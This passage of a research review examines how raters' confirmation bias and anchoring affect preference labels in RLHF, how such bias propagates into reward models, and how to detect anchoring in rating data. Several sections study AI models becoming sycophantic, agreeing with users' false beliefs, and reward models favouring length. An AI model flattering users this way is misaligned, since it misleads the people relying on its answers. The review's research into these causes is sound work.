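| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is modest, and ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Much of the preference also comes from cases where agreeing was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter people.

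The figure of 23.4 for Chatbot Arena stands out. People who vote there write their own prompts, so an answer that agrees with the user also agrees with the rater. If raters favour their own beliefs, the preference for agreement should be strong in Chatbot Arena and weaker in HH-RLHF, where raters judged in an assumed role. The data fit this pattern for invalid claims about morals or relationships, but for valid factual claims the preference is almost identical in the two datasets.

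I wouldn't put much weight on this comparison, though it points in an interesting direction.

The datasets differ in their prompts, models and participants. An AI rater assigned the "invalid" label, although its verdicts matched human ones about 92% of the time in validation tests.

Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the rater was not the user. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Crowdworkers without internet access chose between an answer that convincingly agreed with the user and one that explained the mistake. Five people judged each pair. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise.

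These raters had no personal reason to want the user flattered. Some may have held the misconception, since many are widespread. Others may have had no opinion and found the false answer persuasive, particularly because the researchers had selected each one as the best of 4,096 attempts. Only the first group could be showing confirmation bias, but the experiment didn't ask raters what they believed beforehand.

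### Studies that measure what raters believe

The obvious way to fill this gap is to ask raters for their opinions and compare those opinions with their ratings. In *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju proposed this for crowdworkers who label text as biased or neutral.

In *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks*, Draws, La Barbera and colleagues reanalysed data from 200 American crowdworkers who had judged statements by politicians in the United States and Australia. Professional fact-checkers had already rated the same statements. The workers generally overestimated how true the statements were. There was also a slight trend for them, especially Republicans, to overrate statements that fitted their own politics.

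Draws and colleagues treated this as a hypothesis to test. They point out that workers might overrate a statement because they like the politician who made it, regardless of whether they already believed the claim. Their preregistered follow-up found that liking the politician could affect judgements, as could workers' overconfidence and belief in science. Raters comparing two unsigned chatbot answers are not judging a politician's statement, so the effect of liking the speaker may not carry over.

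Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about the disease were true. Each judge gave a first answer and then talked to an AI adviser, which the researchers had assigned to argue for one side regardless of the truth. In other sessions, two AI advisers argued against each other.

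In the debate sessions, the sceptics' first answers were 62% accurate, compared with 64% for the mainstream group. The groups could still have made opposite mistakes, each wrongly accepting claims that suited it. But people's broad views about the pandemic clearly didn't determine how they judged a particular claim about masks.

The sessions with a single adviser show how firmly people held to their first answer.

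| What the adviser argued | Sessions | Judges who switched answers |
|---|---|---|
| For the judge's answer, which was right | 135 | 10% |
| For the judge's answer, which was wrong | 90 | 19% |
| Against the judge's answer, which was right | 140 | 51% |
| Against the judge's answer, which was wrong | 83 | 75% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges switched answers in about 60% of the sessions where the adviser disagreed with them, including half of those where they had been right to begin with. The paper says disagreement often triggered resistance, but these figures suggest that judges gave way too easily. If confirmation bias was at work, a fluent AI arguing for the other side usually overcame it. The second row is more worrying for RLHF. When the adviser supported a mistake the judge had already made, 81% of judges kept it, though this wasn't necessarily bias, since they had heard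 only one side.

Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% when people heard both sides in a debate, but slipped from 61% to 60% when they heard one adviser. Carro, Mester and colleagues found a similar difference in experiments with 507 people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They chose obscure scientific and technological topics on which a false general belief makes specific false claims seem more likely. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will tend to misjudge claims about how governments regulated them. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single adviser left it about the same, at 51% before and 49% after.

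The debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give, so it had more room to improve, and some of the gain may be chance. Still, both studies suggest that people's prior beliefs shift fairly easily when somebody presents the other side. A rater comparing two answers may see the other side if the answers happen to disagree, but if both share her mistake, neither gives her a reason to doubt it.

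### Beliefs about the model

A rater may also have an opinion of the model. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) used a simulated self-driving car to test whether changing that opinion changes preferences. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in each pair showed legal driving, but one was faster and the other more cautious.

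People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clips more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was fairly small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we pick one person at random from each group, the chance that the one who saw the crash is more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

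The analysis leaves out a lot of data. The researchers recruited 259 people, and 146 passed their quality checks. They then removed eight more at random to get three equal groups of 46, and used only the answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. The videos could have changed which answers people felt confident about, which would make the remaining answers not fully comparable across groups. The result is believable, but it needs a replication that keeps all the answers.

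Even if this finding holds up, it doesn't show that the raters made a mistake. Dandekar and colleagues give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but a rater who knows that the car steers badly should prefer the inland road, because a car trained to take the cliff road may fall off. On this view, raters should consider what the car will be able to do after training. In a simulation where the agent acted at random half the time, it scored −7.4 when the simulated rater allowed for this and −8.5 when the rater assumed perfect behaviour.

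The bias is having the wrong belief about the car, or giving that belief too much weight. One crash video is weak evidence, and the experimenters chose it to make an impression. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, similarly argue that feedback becomes unreliable when evaluators misunderstand what an AI system is doing. They propose modelling those mistaken beliefs so that developers can interpret the feedback correctly.

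The argument is weaker for chatbot answers. A preference between two ways of driving depends on what the car might do next, but a finished explanation of how to reheat rice is equally accurate whichever model wrote it. The model's reputation should matter only for claims the rater can't check. A rater who can check the claims but still forgives a well-regarded model's errors is biased.

### The rater's own earlier choice

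Psychology experiments show that making a choice can change how people weigh later evidence. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when somebody changes their choice. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After some choices, a new page showed the selected answer and asked the worker to explain why it was better. On four of the 20 trials, the page secretly showed the answer the worker had rejected, under a heading saying they had selected it.

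Workers failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. The explanations they wrote give a better idea of what was going on:

| Explanation after a swap | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|
| Said that this wasn't the answer they chose | 9% |
| Described the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped answer | 21% |
| Too vague to match either answer | 35.5% |

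In about a third of cases, workers didn't object to the swap but still seemed to remember something about their real choice. The 21% who praised the swapped answer are the clearest cases of people defending a choice they never made. One worker had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but after the swap praised the other answer as accurate, even though it called Lucifer a planet.

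The results suggest that raters remember their choices poorly or have little attachment to them. This is plausible for short answers to strangers' questions, which raters may forget within seconds. The page also showed only one answer, without its letter, so raters had nothing to compare it with. About 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards, so some may have noticed and kept quiet. Professional rating software often keeps both answers visible, which should make a swap much easier to spot.

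The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were wrong. Each worker compared both answers and chose one before the swap, and in ordinary RLHF the developer records that first choice. A person can make a sensible choice and later forget it. To find out whether the choices were unstable, Wu would have needed to show people the same pairs again and see whether they chose differently.

Wu reports that the workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which suggests that the answers in many of these pairs were hard to choose between. But that figure measures disagreement between different people and doesn't depend on the swaps. Wu's separate experiment with deliberately flipped labels, which the next section covers, shows how wrong labels affect a reward model, but it doesn't measure how many real labels are wrong.

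The findings give reasons to expect both less and more confirmation bias. Raters who barely remember a choice have little reason to protect it when they judge the next item. But if the software reminds them what they chose, for example by showing a reviewer her earlier verdict at the top of the page, some will find reasons to support it, even if it isn't the choice they made.

### When is it wrong to prefer an agreeable answer?

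Raters who favour what they already believe may or may not be making a mistake, depending on what they are supposed to be judging. Suppose a rater prefers an answer that says reheated rice is always poisonous, because she has always believed it. She has made a factual error that could mislead users. But a vegetarian rater who prefers an essay because it says eating meat is wrong may have done what the developer wanted.

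*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles a developer can give raters. It can have them apply its own standards to cases it has no time to consider. It can treat their answers as evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes. Or it can give a representative group of people the authority to decide how the system behaves.

The vegetarian's choice is legitimate if the developer has given raters authority over moral questions. It is a mistake if the developer asked him to predict what most people would find acceptable, since most people eat meat, or to reward balanced answers whatever he thinks of the conclusion. The other rater's belief about rice is evidence of what people think, but it can't make the answer accurate.

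Confirmation bias is still possible on a question of values. If the developer asks which essay is better argued, and the vegetarian overlooks gaps in the one he agrees with, he is doing what the students in Lord's experiment did with studies on capital punishment. He is entitled to his view on meat, but it shouldn't affect how he rates the argument.

An unrepresentative group of raters is a separate problem. If vegetarians are heavily overrepresented, the ratings will misrepresent the public even if every rater judges fairly. The developer has to recruit different people, because more careful reading won't fix that. But if most raters share a false belief about rice, recruiting a more representative group may not help, because the public may share it too.

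Many real prompts mix facts and values. An answer about whether cities should ban diesel cars contains factual claims about pollution and a value judgement about how much freedom drivers should have. If a rater only marks which answer is better, the developer can't tell which part decided the choice. Coyne recommends splitting the rating into separate dimensions, so that the developer can use experts for the facts and a representative group for the values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly give religious and value-based claims their own category in their analysis, so that their AI rater doesn't have to call them true or false.

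Treating value ratings as legitimate preferences also assumes that raters have a preference to express. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that they often don't. People answer survey questions without holding a real opinion, or form one on the spot from the context, and Ghafouri and colleagues say this is common for the value judgements that matter most in training AI systems. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Some of that change may have come from losing those raters' real opinions along with their noise. But a rater who gives inconsistent answers about harm isn't reliably favouring what she already believes, because she may not have a belief on that question.

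## What do biased ratings do to the trained model?

A rater's bias changes the trained model only if the reward model learns it, and the size of the change depends on how hard the developer optimises for reward. Biases that push ratings in unrelated directions mostly weaken the reward model, while biases that consistently favour one kind of answer can teach it an unintended preference. Reinforcement learning can then make that preference much stronger than it was among the raters. The evidence comes from mathematics, simulations and experiments in which researchers deliberately altered labels. None of these studies follows a bias measured in real raters through to a finished model.

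### Adding bias to the Bradley–Terry formula

We can add a term b to the standard formula for the pull of the rater's own belief:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + b)))

The bias term is positive if the rater's belief favours answer A and negative if it favours answer B. Suppose A says reheated rice is safe if you chilled it quickly, B says to throw it away, and A deserves a reward 0.5 higher than B. Without bias, A gets 62% of the votes. If each rater's belief shifts that difference by 0.8 towards the answer she favours, raters who already think the rice is safe choose A 79% of the time, and raters who think it is poisonous choose A 43% of the time.

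The reward model learns only from the overall share of votes. With unlimited ratings, it would infer these gaps:

| Raters | Votes for the better answer | Inferred reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 62% | 0.50 |
| Biased, all agree with the better answer | 79% | 1.30 |
| Biased, beliefs evenly split | 61% | 0.43 |
| Biased, 80% disagree with the better answer | 50% | −0.01 |
| Biased, all disagree with the better answer | 43% | −0.30 |

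An even split among raters does very little harm to the reward model. When 80% of raters choose the worse of two answers, the model no longer distinguishes between them, and with a larger majority it scores the worse one higher.

Bias changes raters' choices most when the two answers are close in quality. If they are equally good, a bias of 0.8 toward B cuts A's share of those choices from 50% to 31%. If A is better by 3, the same bias cuts its share only from 95% to 90%.

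One wrong result about rice has little effect on a reward model, which learns from patterns across many thousands of pairs. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a public reward model whose training data included Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. On 26% of the pairs in that dataset, the model gave the higher score to the answer the human had rejected. The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo label the pairs. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human on 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with the human both before and after training on the dataset, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed both times. The reward model therefore seems to override many labels that don't fit the general pattern, and some of those labels are probably rater errors.

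A bias is more likely to reach the trained model when it is consistent across many ratings. If most raters are too cautious about food, they will prefer cautious answers to prompts about rice, eggs and shellfish, and the reward model may then give higher scores to cautious answers about foods that didn't appear in the ratings.

### How optimisation enlarges a small lean

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty that keeps the main model from moving too far from where it started. If the training works perfectly, the result follows a simple rule:

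new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

Here β is the strength of the optimisation. In the last row of the table, the wrong answer got only 57% of the raters' votes and has a reward 0.3 higher. Suppose the model can give only these two answers and gives the wrong one 20% of the time before training. Training raises this to 25% if β is 1, 53% if β is 5, and 83% if β is 10.

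Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same rule to work out when training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. They divide the possible answers to a prompt into those that agree with the user and those that correct her. A mixed pair has one of each. Their mixed-pair bias statistic is the average, over all mixed pairs, of

log( P(raters prefer the agreeing answer) / P(raters prefer the correcting answer) )

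with each answer weighted by how often the starting model would write it. If the statistic is positive, the reward model gives agreeing answers more reward on average, and light optimisation makes the model agree with false beliefs more often. If it is negative, the model agrees less often.

Agreeing answers can win most of the votes while the statistic is still negative. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons with corrections, while the other 10% are absurd and win only 1%. Agreeing answers then win 54% of the votes overall, but the statistic is about −0.09, so light optimisation would make the model slightly less sycophantic.

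The result assumes unlimited ratings, a reward model that can fit any pattern of rewards, and raters whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. When the choices don't follow the formula, the statistic can indicate the wrong direction unless it is large compared with the reward model's error. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four answers where this happens.

Strong optimisation can also reverse the prediction. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 99 in 100 corrections have a reward of 0 and the other one is superb, with a reward of 3. A model that initially agrees half the time will agree 70% of the time at a β of 1 but only 20% at a β of 3, where the rare superb correction outweighs everything else. A model that initially almost never agrees with a particular false belief will change little under light optimisation, whatever the raters prefer.

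### Do real reward models lean toward agreement?

Shapira and colleagues measured how common this lean is, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each question, they had language models write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

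They then tested best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger N made sycophantic answers more common on prompts where the reward model leaned toward agreement, and less common on the other prompts. A model trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

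The best-of-N result is largely expected, since the same reward model measured the lean and picked the answers. The 30% to 40% figure is more informative, but it may be too high. The agreeing answers came from a model instructed to support the user, so some may have scored well for their encouraging tone. The experiments also began with finished reward models and didn't examine the raters, so they can't show that rater bias caused the lean.

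Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that egocentric bias could lead raters to endorse answers that match their own beliefs, and that reward models would then reward sycophancy. But if raters judge strangers' prompts and favour their own beliefs, the trained model should repeat the raters' majority view to everyone, including users who reject it. The bias rewards sycophancy only when the rater shares the user's belief, which is most likely when the rater wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues accordingly conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, but they don't test this.

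### A simulation with raters who share a bias

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, simulated training on biased labels. They used questions designed to trigger 29 cognitive biases, including anchoring, and paired the correct answer to each question with the answer a biased person would tend to give. They marked the biased answer as the winner in three out of every four pairs, trained a reward model on those labels, and then used it to train a language model.

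| Training | Correct answers on new questions |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| Equal numbers of biased and correct labels | 47.9% |
| Three biased labels for each correct one | 1.8% |
| Five biased labels for each correct one | 1.8% |

A quarter of the labels in the main experiment favoured the correct answer, but the trained model almost never gave it. Horter and colleagues also tried building in the assumption that raters were less reliable in general, by multiplying the reward gap in the formula by a smaller constant. The trained model still got only about 1.7% right. That adjustment gives every label less influence, so the biased labels still outweigh the correct ones. Reducing the weight of only the labels that look biased worked much better, and a later section covers that method.

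These figures show how bad the damage can get, and they are probably far from typical. No humans rated anything, the simulated majority was wrong about every question in the same way, and a question with two options leaves little room for a partly right answer. Real raters judge a mixture of prompts, many of which probably don't trigger a shared bias.

### What happens when someone flips the labels

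Wu tested how wrong labels affect reward models by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in some of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. The two reward models had 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Wu measured the reward signal as the average gap between the rewards for the preferred and rejected responses in held-out test pairs. The gap halved when Wu flipped about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

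Developers often check a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it gives the human's choice the higher score. With 10% of the labels flipped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, even though the reward model scored a different answer higher than the version trained on unflipped labels did on 11% of the test pairs. With 30% flipped, accuracy fell by 4.5 points.

Most of the flips were random, but Wu also flipped 30% of the labels in two targeted ways. Flipping the pairs with the largest reward gaps left the signal largely intact, while flipping those with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute a disproportionate share of what the reward model learns. The result is still surprising, because a wrong label on a clear pair contradicts the rest of the data much more strongly, and a replication on another dataset would be useful. If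 the result holds up, biased ratings are likely to be especially harmful, because a rater's beliefs have the most influence on close pairs.

The corrupted reward models also chose worse answers. For each of 200 prompts, Wu had a language model write 64 answers, let the corrupted reward models pick the best, and scored the picks with the clean reward model. With clean labels, picking from 64 answers improved the score by 0.335. The benefit shrank as Wu flipped more labels and disappeared at 50%, where labels carry no information. Yet every corrupted reward model gave its own picks higher scores as the number of answers grew, so a developer who looked only at those scores would think the process was working.

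The reward models also relied more on length as the labels got worse. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped. The random errors did not favor long answers, but they weakened the real signal in the labels, so length, which the models already used as a shortcut, had more influence on the reward.

The flips were artificial rather than mistakes made by raters. HH-RLHF already contained errors before Wu added any, so the thresholds apply only to the added errors. Because Wu used the clean reward model as the standard, the experiment couldn't detect bias already present in the original ratings.

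Removing one bias from a reward model can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty on long answers. Its answers got shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Training without the penalty produced neither the rise in confidence nor the drop in accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a fix has removed the problem or moved it elsewhere, because the trained model writes different answers from the ones in the test. A developer who removes the reward for agreement could have the same problem.

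### Why tolerance of random noise doesn't settle the question

Several studies suggest that reward models still perform well when some of their training labels are wrong. Shen, Sharma and Qin, in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), found that performance was unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels were flipped. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained with 25% random labels remained competitive with one trained on clean labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes an experiment in which 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels differed from the noiseless ones. The relationship the researchers were studying still held, though they suspect that averaging out the noise takes more data.

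The formula explains why. If a random fraction f of the votes is flipped, an answer that would have won a share P of them instead wins

0.5 + (1 − 2f) × (P − 0.5)

This stays above one half as long as P is above one half and f is below one half, so random flips never put the worse answer ahead.

This safeguard doesn't work against shared bias. In the rice example, the better answer deserves 62 votes out of 100. If 20 of the 100 votes are flipped at random, it still gets about 57. If all the raters believe the rice is poisonous, about 20 votes also change, but they all turn against the better answer, which drops to 43 and loses.

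*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) compares two kinds of labelling error in a simulation of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the main model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. One version flipped labels at random, and the other flipped them at the same overall rate but depending on a feature unrelated to the true preference. The angle between the learned preference and the true one, where 0 is perfect, was 0.383 with random flips and 0.591 with feature-dependent flips. With correct labels it was about 0.15 in both versions. A standard correction for the overall flip rate left both angles practically unchanged.

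Even random noise may do more harm than the tolerance studies suggest, because most of them score the reward model, not the model it trains. Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with DPO after randomly flipping 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels. Its win rates against a version trained on clean labels were 45.9%, 41.7% and 34.5%, where 50% would mean the two were equally good. These results don't directly contradict the other studies, because an AI rater judged the comparisons and DPO may be more sensitive to noise than methods with a separate reward model.

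*Beyond Binary Preferences* found that performance also stayed stable when ratings were shifted systematically along the scale. But if a shift affects all pairs alike, whatever the answers say, it doesn't train the reward model to prefer one kind of content, so this result may not extend to other systematic errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the dangerous errors are those that many raters share and that lean one way on particular kinds of prompt. Simulations by Luo and by Horter support this theoretical prediction.

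It is also hard to know in advance which errors are random. Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters who judged harm inconsistently also tended to be more permissive, so their seemingly random errors would teach a reward model to tolerate more harm.

### How anchoring would reach the model

Researchers don't seem to have trained reward models on ratings collected with and without an anchor, so the claims below are inferences from the formula and the annotation studies described earlier.

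If a developer builds pairs from separate scores and each rater sees the answers in a new random order, the influence of the preceding item largely cancels out, as the first section explained. The remaining influence shrinks the reward gap slightly, as the even split of beliefs does in the table, but the better answer should still receive the higher reward.

If all raters see the answers in the same order, their errors don't cancel out, and the harm to the reward model depends on that order. If the order is unrelated to the answers' content, the errors will sometimes favour long answers and sometimes short ones, and across thousands of pairs they should behave much like random noise. The harm is greater if the order is related to content. For example, if raters judge each answer against the one before it, and one system's long answers always follow another system's bad ones, the reward model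 may learn to favour length.

A suggested label can do this even without a fixed order. Suppose two answers are equally good, one is longer, and the software marks one as the suggested winner, which raises the log-odds that each rater picks it by 0.8. If the software chooses the suggestion by coin toss, the longer answer wins half the votes on average across many pairs, so length earns no reward. If the suggestions come from an AI rater that favours the longer answer 80% of the time, the longer answer wins 61% of the votes, and the reward model learns to give it a bonus of about 0.46, even if no human rater prefers longer answers.

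The closest experiment is in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), where people labelled text for hate speech and offensive language using different versions of the annotation screen. The version used affected the models trained on those labels, and one version led to the worst performance on offensive language but the best on hate speech. The researchers couldn't separate the possible causes. They suspected that boredom and fatigue lowered the quality of labels in the second half of the task, but they hadn't yet tested for fatigue or order effects.

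## How can anchoring be detected in rating data?

To detect anchoring, an analyst has to show that raters score the same answer differently depending on what they saw before it. This requires a record of what each rater saw and in what order, and public preference datasets usually contain only part of that record. With a good record, a regression can estimate how much one score influences the next, but strict raters, tired raters and badly ordered queues can all produce similar estimates. Experiments that randomise what raters see provide much clearer evidence. Most of these methods come from annotation research, university admissions and educational testing, not from commercial RLHF.

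### What a developer has to record

A useful log records who gave each rating, when, and at what position in the queue. It also records everything on the rater's screen, such as suggested labels, other people's scores, model names and the starting position of any slider. The "feedback state" that Metz and colleagues propose could serve as a checklist, because it covers the person, the interface and the model.

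Analysts can't detect an anchor that never changes, even with a complete log. In the translation data that Mathur and colleagues analysed, raters used a slider that always started at its midpoint. If the midpoint pulled scores toward 50, no analysis of those scores could show it, because there are no scores from a different starting point to compare them with.

The public data from Chatbot Arena have some of the information needed to detect anchoring. LMSYS (2023), the group that started the site, released 33,000 conversations with an anonymised user ID and a timestamp for each vote, so an analyst can put one person's votes in order. A later release of 140,000 conversations, described by LMArena (2025), lists a session ID and each vote's position in the session, but no user ID or timestamp. About 70% of votes are the first in their session, so there is no earlier vote to compare them with.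 According to AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, prompts also almost never recur across pairs of models, so an analyst can't use other people's votes to judge how good a particular answer was.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* reports that other preference datasets often include timestamps, but their rater IDs are unreliable and they usually lack records of breaks, workload and earlier content. Ghafouri and colleagues, however, say the most widely used datasets lack the repeated items or timing information that their checks require.

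### Regressing each score on the one before

Mathur and colleagues used a simple equation:

current score = b0 + b1 × previous score + b2 × item quality + error

Here b0 is a baseline, b2 measures how closely scores follow the item's quality, and b1 measures the influence of the previous score. A positive b1 suggests assimilation, while a negative one suggests contrast or, in yes/no tasks, the gambler's fallacy. The quality measure should come from experts, or from other raters who saw the items in different orders.

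In the invented ratings below, one rater gives the first answer a 6 and then scores six more answers on a scale of 1 to 7.

| Answer | Quality | Her previous score | Her score | Score minus quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 6 | 5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 5 | 2 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2 | 3 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 6 | 2 | +0.5 |
| 7 | 4.5 | 2 | 4 | −0.5 |

Answers 2 and 7 are equally good, but the rater gave one a 5 after giving the previous answer a 6, and the other a 4 after giving the previous answer a 2. Fitting the equation to all six rows gives a b1 of 0.25, so each extra point she gives one answer adds a quarter of a point to her rating of the next. Six ratings would be far too few in practice, and real scores are much noisier.

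b1 can be near zero even when the previous item influences raters. If raters assimilate when two consecutive answers are similar in quality and contrast when the answers are very different, the two effects can cancel out. An analyst can check for this by fitting the equation separately to pairs with small and large differences in quality.

### Patterns that look like anchoring

Some raters are more generous than others, so in pooled data high scores tend to follow other high scores because the same generous rater gave both. If differences in generosity account for 10% of the variance in scores, b1 will be about 0.10 even if nobody is anchored. That is more than three times the 0.030 that Mathur and colleagues found among good raters.

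Similar items may also sit next to each other, for example because the software groups answers by topic. A perfect measure of quality would correct for this, but real measures are noisy, so the previous score adds some information about the current item. Suppose the qualities of neighbouring answers correlate at 0.5, 80% of the variance in the quality measure reflects true quality, and half the variance in raters' scores is random error. The regression then gives a b1 of about 0.06 even without anchoring.

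Drift over a session has a similar effect. A rater who gets stricter as she tires tends to give higher scores early and lower scores later, so neighbouring scores resemble each other. If her scores fall steadily by one standard deviation over the session, this alone produces a b1 of about 0.08. Adding the item's position to the equation corrects for steady drift, but if a rater warms up and then tires, the equation needs a curved term for position.

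Subtracting each rater's average from her scores corrects for generous raters, but in short batches it causes an error in the opposite direction. Deviations from an average add up to zero, so if one of a rater's 20 scores is a point above her average, the other 19 must be a point below it in total, an average of about 0.05 each. A high score therefore seems to lead to slightly lower ones, and b1 comes out at about −0.05 when there is no effect. The error is about −0.11 for a batch of 10 and −0.01 for a batch of 100. It shrinks when the equation includes a quality measure that explains much of the variation in scores.

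An analyst who overlooks this could report a contrast effect that doesn't exist or miss a real assimilation effect of the same size. In their yes/no tasks, Mathur and colleagues used a better control, the share of "true" labels the rater gave to all the other items.

Comparing each score with those further back in the queue can help tell these explanations apart. A rater's generosity makes a score resemble the one ten places earlier as much as the one just before it. Drift produces a resemblance that fades slowly with distance. The influence of the preceding item should mostly disappear within a few items, though a striking answer at the start of a batch might have a longer effect.

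### Shuffling the scores

If each rater sees the items in a separate random order, neighbouring items are alike only by chance. The analyst can then run a permutation test, which compares the real b1 with the values obtained after randomly shuffling the order.

In this test, the analyst shuffles the order of each rater's actual scores, keeping each score paired with the quality of its item, and recalculates b1. Repeating this a few thousand times shows which values of b1 to expect if neighbouring ratings do not influence each other. The shuffled data contain the same generous raters and short batches as the real data, so they reproduce the errors these cause in b1.

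For example, suppose 125 raters each score 20 answers, and the analyst subtracts each rater's average from their scores. b1 is 0.00 in the actual data, but in the shuffled data it centres on −0.05, with 95% of values between about −0.09 and −0.01. The actual value is above that range, which suggests assimilation of about 0.05, even though a b1 of 0.00 looks like no effect.

Shuffling also removes any drift, so a rater who slowly got stricter could still appear anchored. Shuffling only within short stretches of the queue, such as ten items at a time, reduces this problem. The test doesn't work if the original order put similar items together, because shuffling breaks up those groups too.

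Another check is to replace the previous score with the quality of the *next* item. A rater can't be influenced by an answer she hasn't seen yet, so this coefficient should be close to zero. If it is as large as the coefficient for the previous item's quality, something other than anchoring is probably responsible.

### The example of admissions reviewers

In *AI-Moderated Decision-Making*, Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley (2022) looked for anchoring in 26,174 decisions by 117 people who reviewed applications to a graduate programme, and in 3,570 decisions by 90 crowdworkers who said whether a product interested them. They correlated each decision with the number of decisions since the person last said yes. The correlation was −0.25 for admissions and −0.22 for products, so a rejection was more likely after a long run of rejections.

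This correlation doesn't account for the applicant's quality or the reviewer's strictness. Suppose half the reviewers accept 50% of applicants, the other half accept 10%, and nobody's decisions depend on earlier ones. The strict reviewers would have long runs of rejections and usually reject the next applicant too, which alone would produce a correlation of about −0.22. These acceptance rates are invented, but they show that a correlation of this size can arise without anchoring. Admissions reviewers also chose their own order, so they may have read similar applications together. The negative direction is also puzzling, because in the paper's opening example an average applicant benefits from coming after weak ones.

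Echterhoff and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict decisions from the applications without using the order in which they were reviewed. The classifier became less confident in the human decision the longer it had been since the reviewer's last yes. They fitted a curve to this decline to estimate the chance that a reviewer was anchored, and used the classifier's predictions to adjust decisions that seemed anchored. This raised agreement with the committee's final decisions by about 2%.

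That improvement is weak evidence that they had found the anchored decisions. The classifier matched the committee on 98% to 99% of applications, while individual reviewers matched it on 84% to 90%, so replacing randomly chosen reviewer decisions with the classifier's would probably have raised agreement too. The curve may still help identify decisions for someone else to review, which Echterhoff and colleagues suggest as an alternative to changing them automatically.

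### Experiments that give clearer answers

A developer who controls the rating software can avoid most of these problems. One option is to show raters a previous score that the software picks at random. The weight that raters give it is

weight = (average score after the high number − average score after the low number) / (high number − low number)

If raters average 4.8 after seeing a 6 and 4.2 after seeing a 3, the weight of the number they saw is 0.6/3, or 0.2. All of this weight is anchoring only if raters know the number is random. A slider with a random starting position is a simple version of this test that requires no deception. In either case, the developer should keep the affected ratings out of the training data.

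A developer can test whether the preceding item influences a rating by showing the same middling answer after an excellent one to a random half of the raters and after a dreadful one to the rest. Everyone rates the same answer, so its quality can't explain a difference between the groups, and random assignment balances generous and strict raters. The result may not apply to ordinary queues, where most neighbouring answers are less extreme.

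One way to detect anchoring is to have a rater score the same answer in two sessions, after a different answer each time. If she anchors on the preceding score, she should tend to rate the repeated answer higher in the session where that score was higher. The translation batches that Mathur and colleagues analysed included 10 repeats among 100 items to check raters' reliability, so some existing data could support this test. The test's main weakness is that the rater may remember her first score and anchor on that, though a longer gap between sessions makes this less likely.

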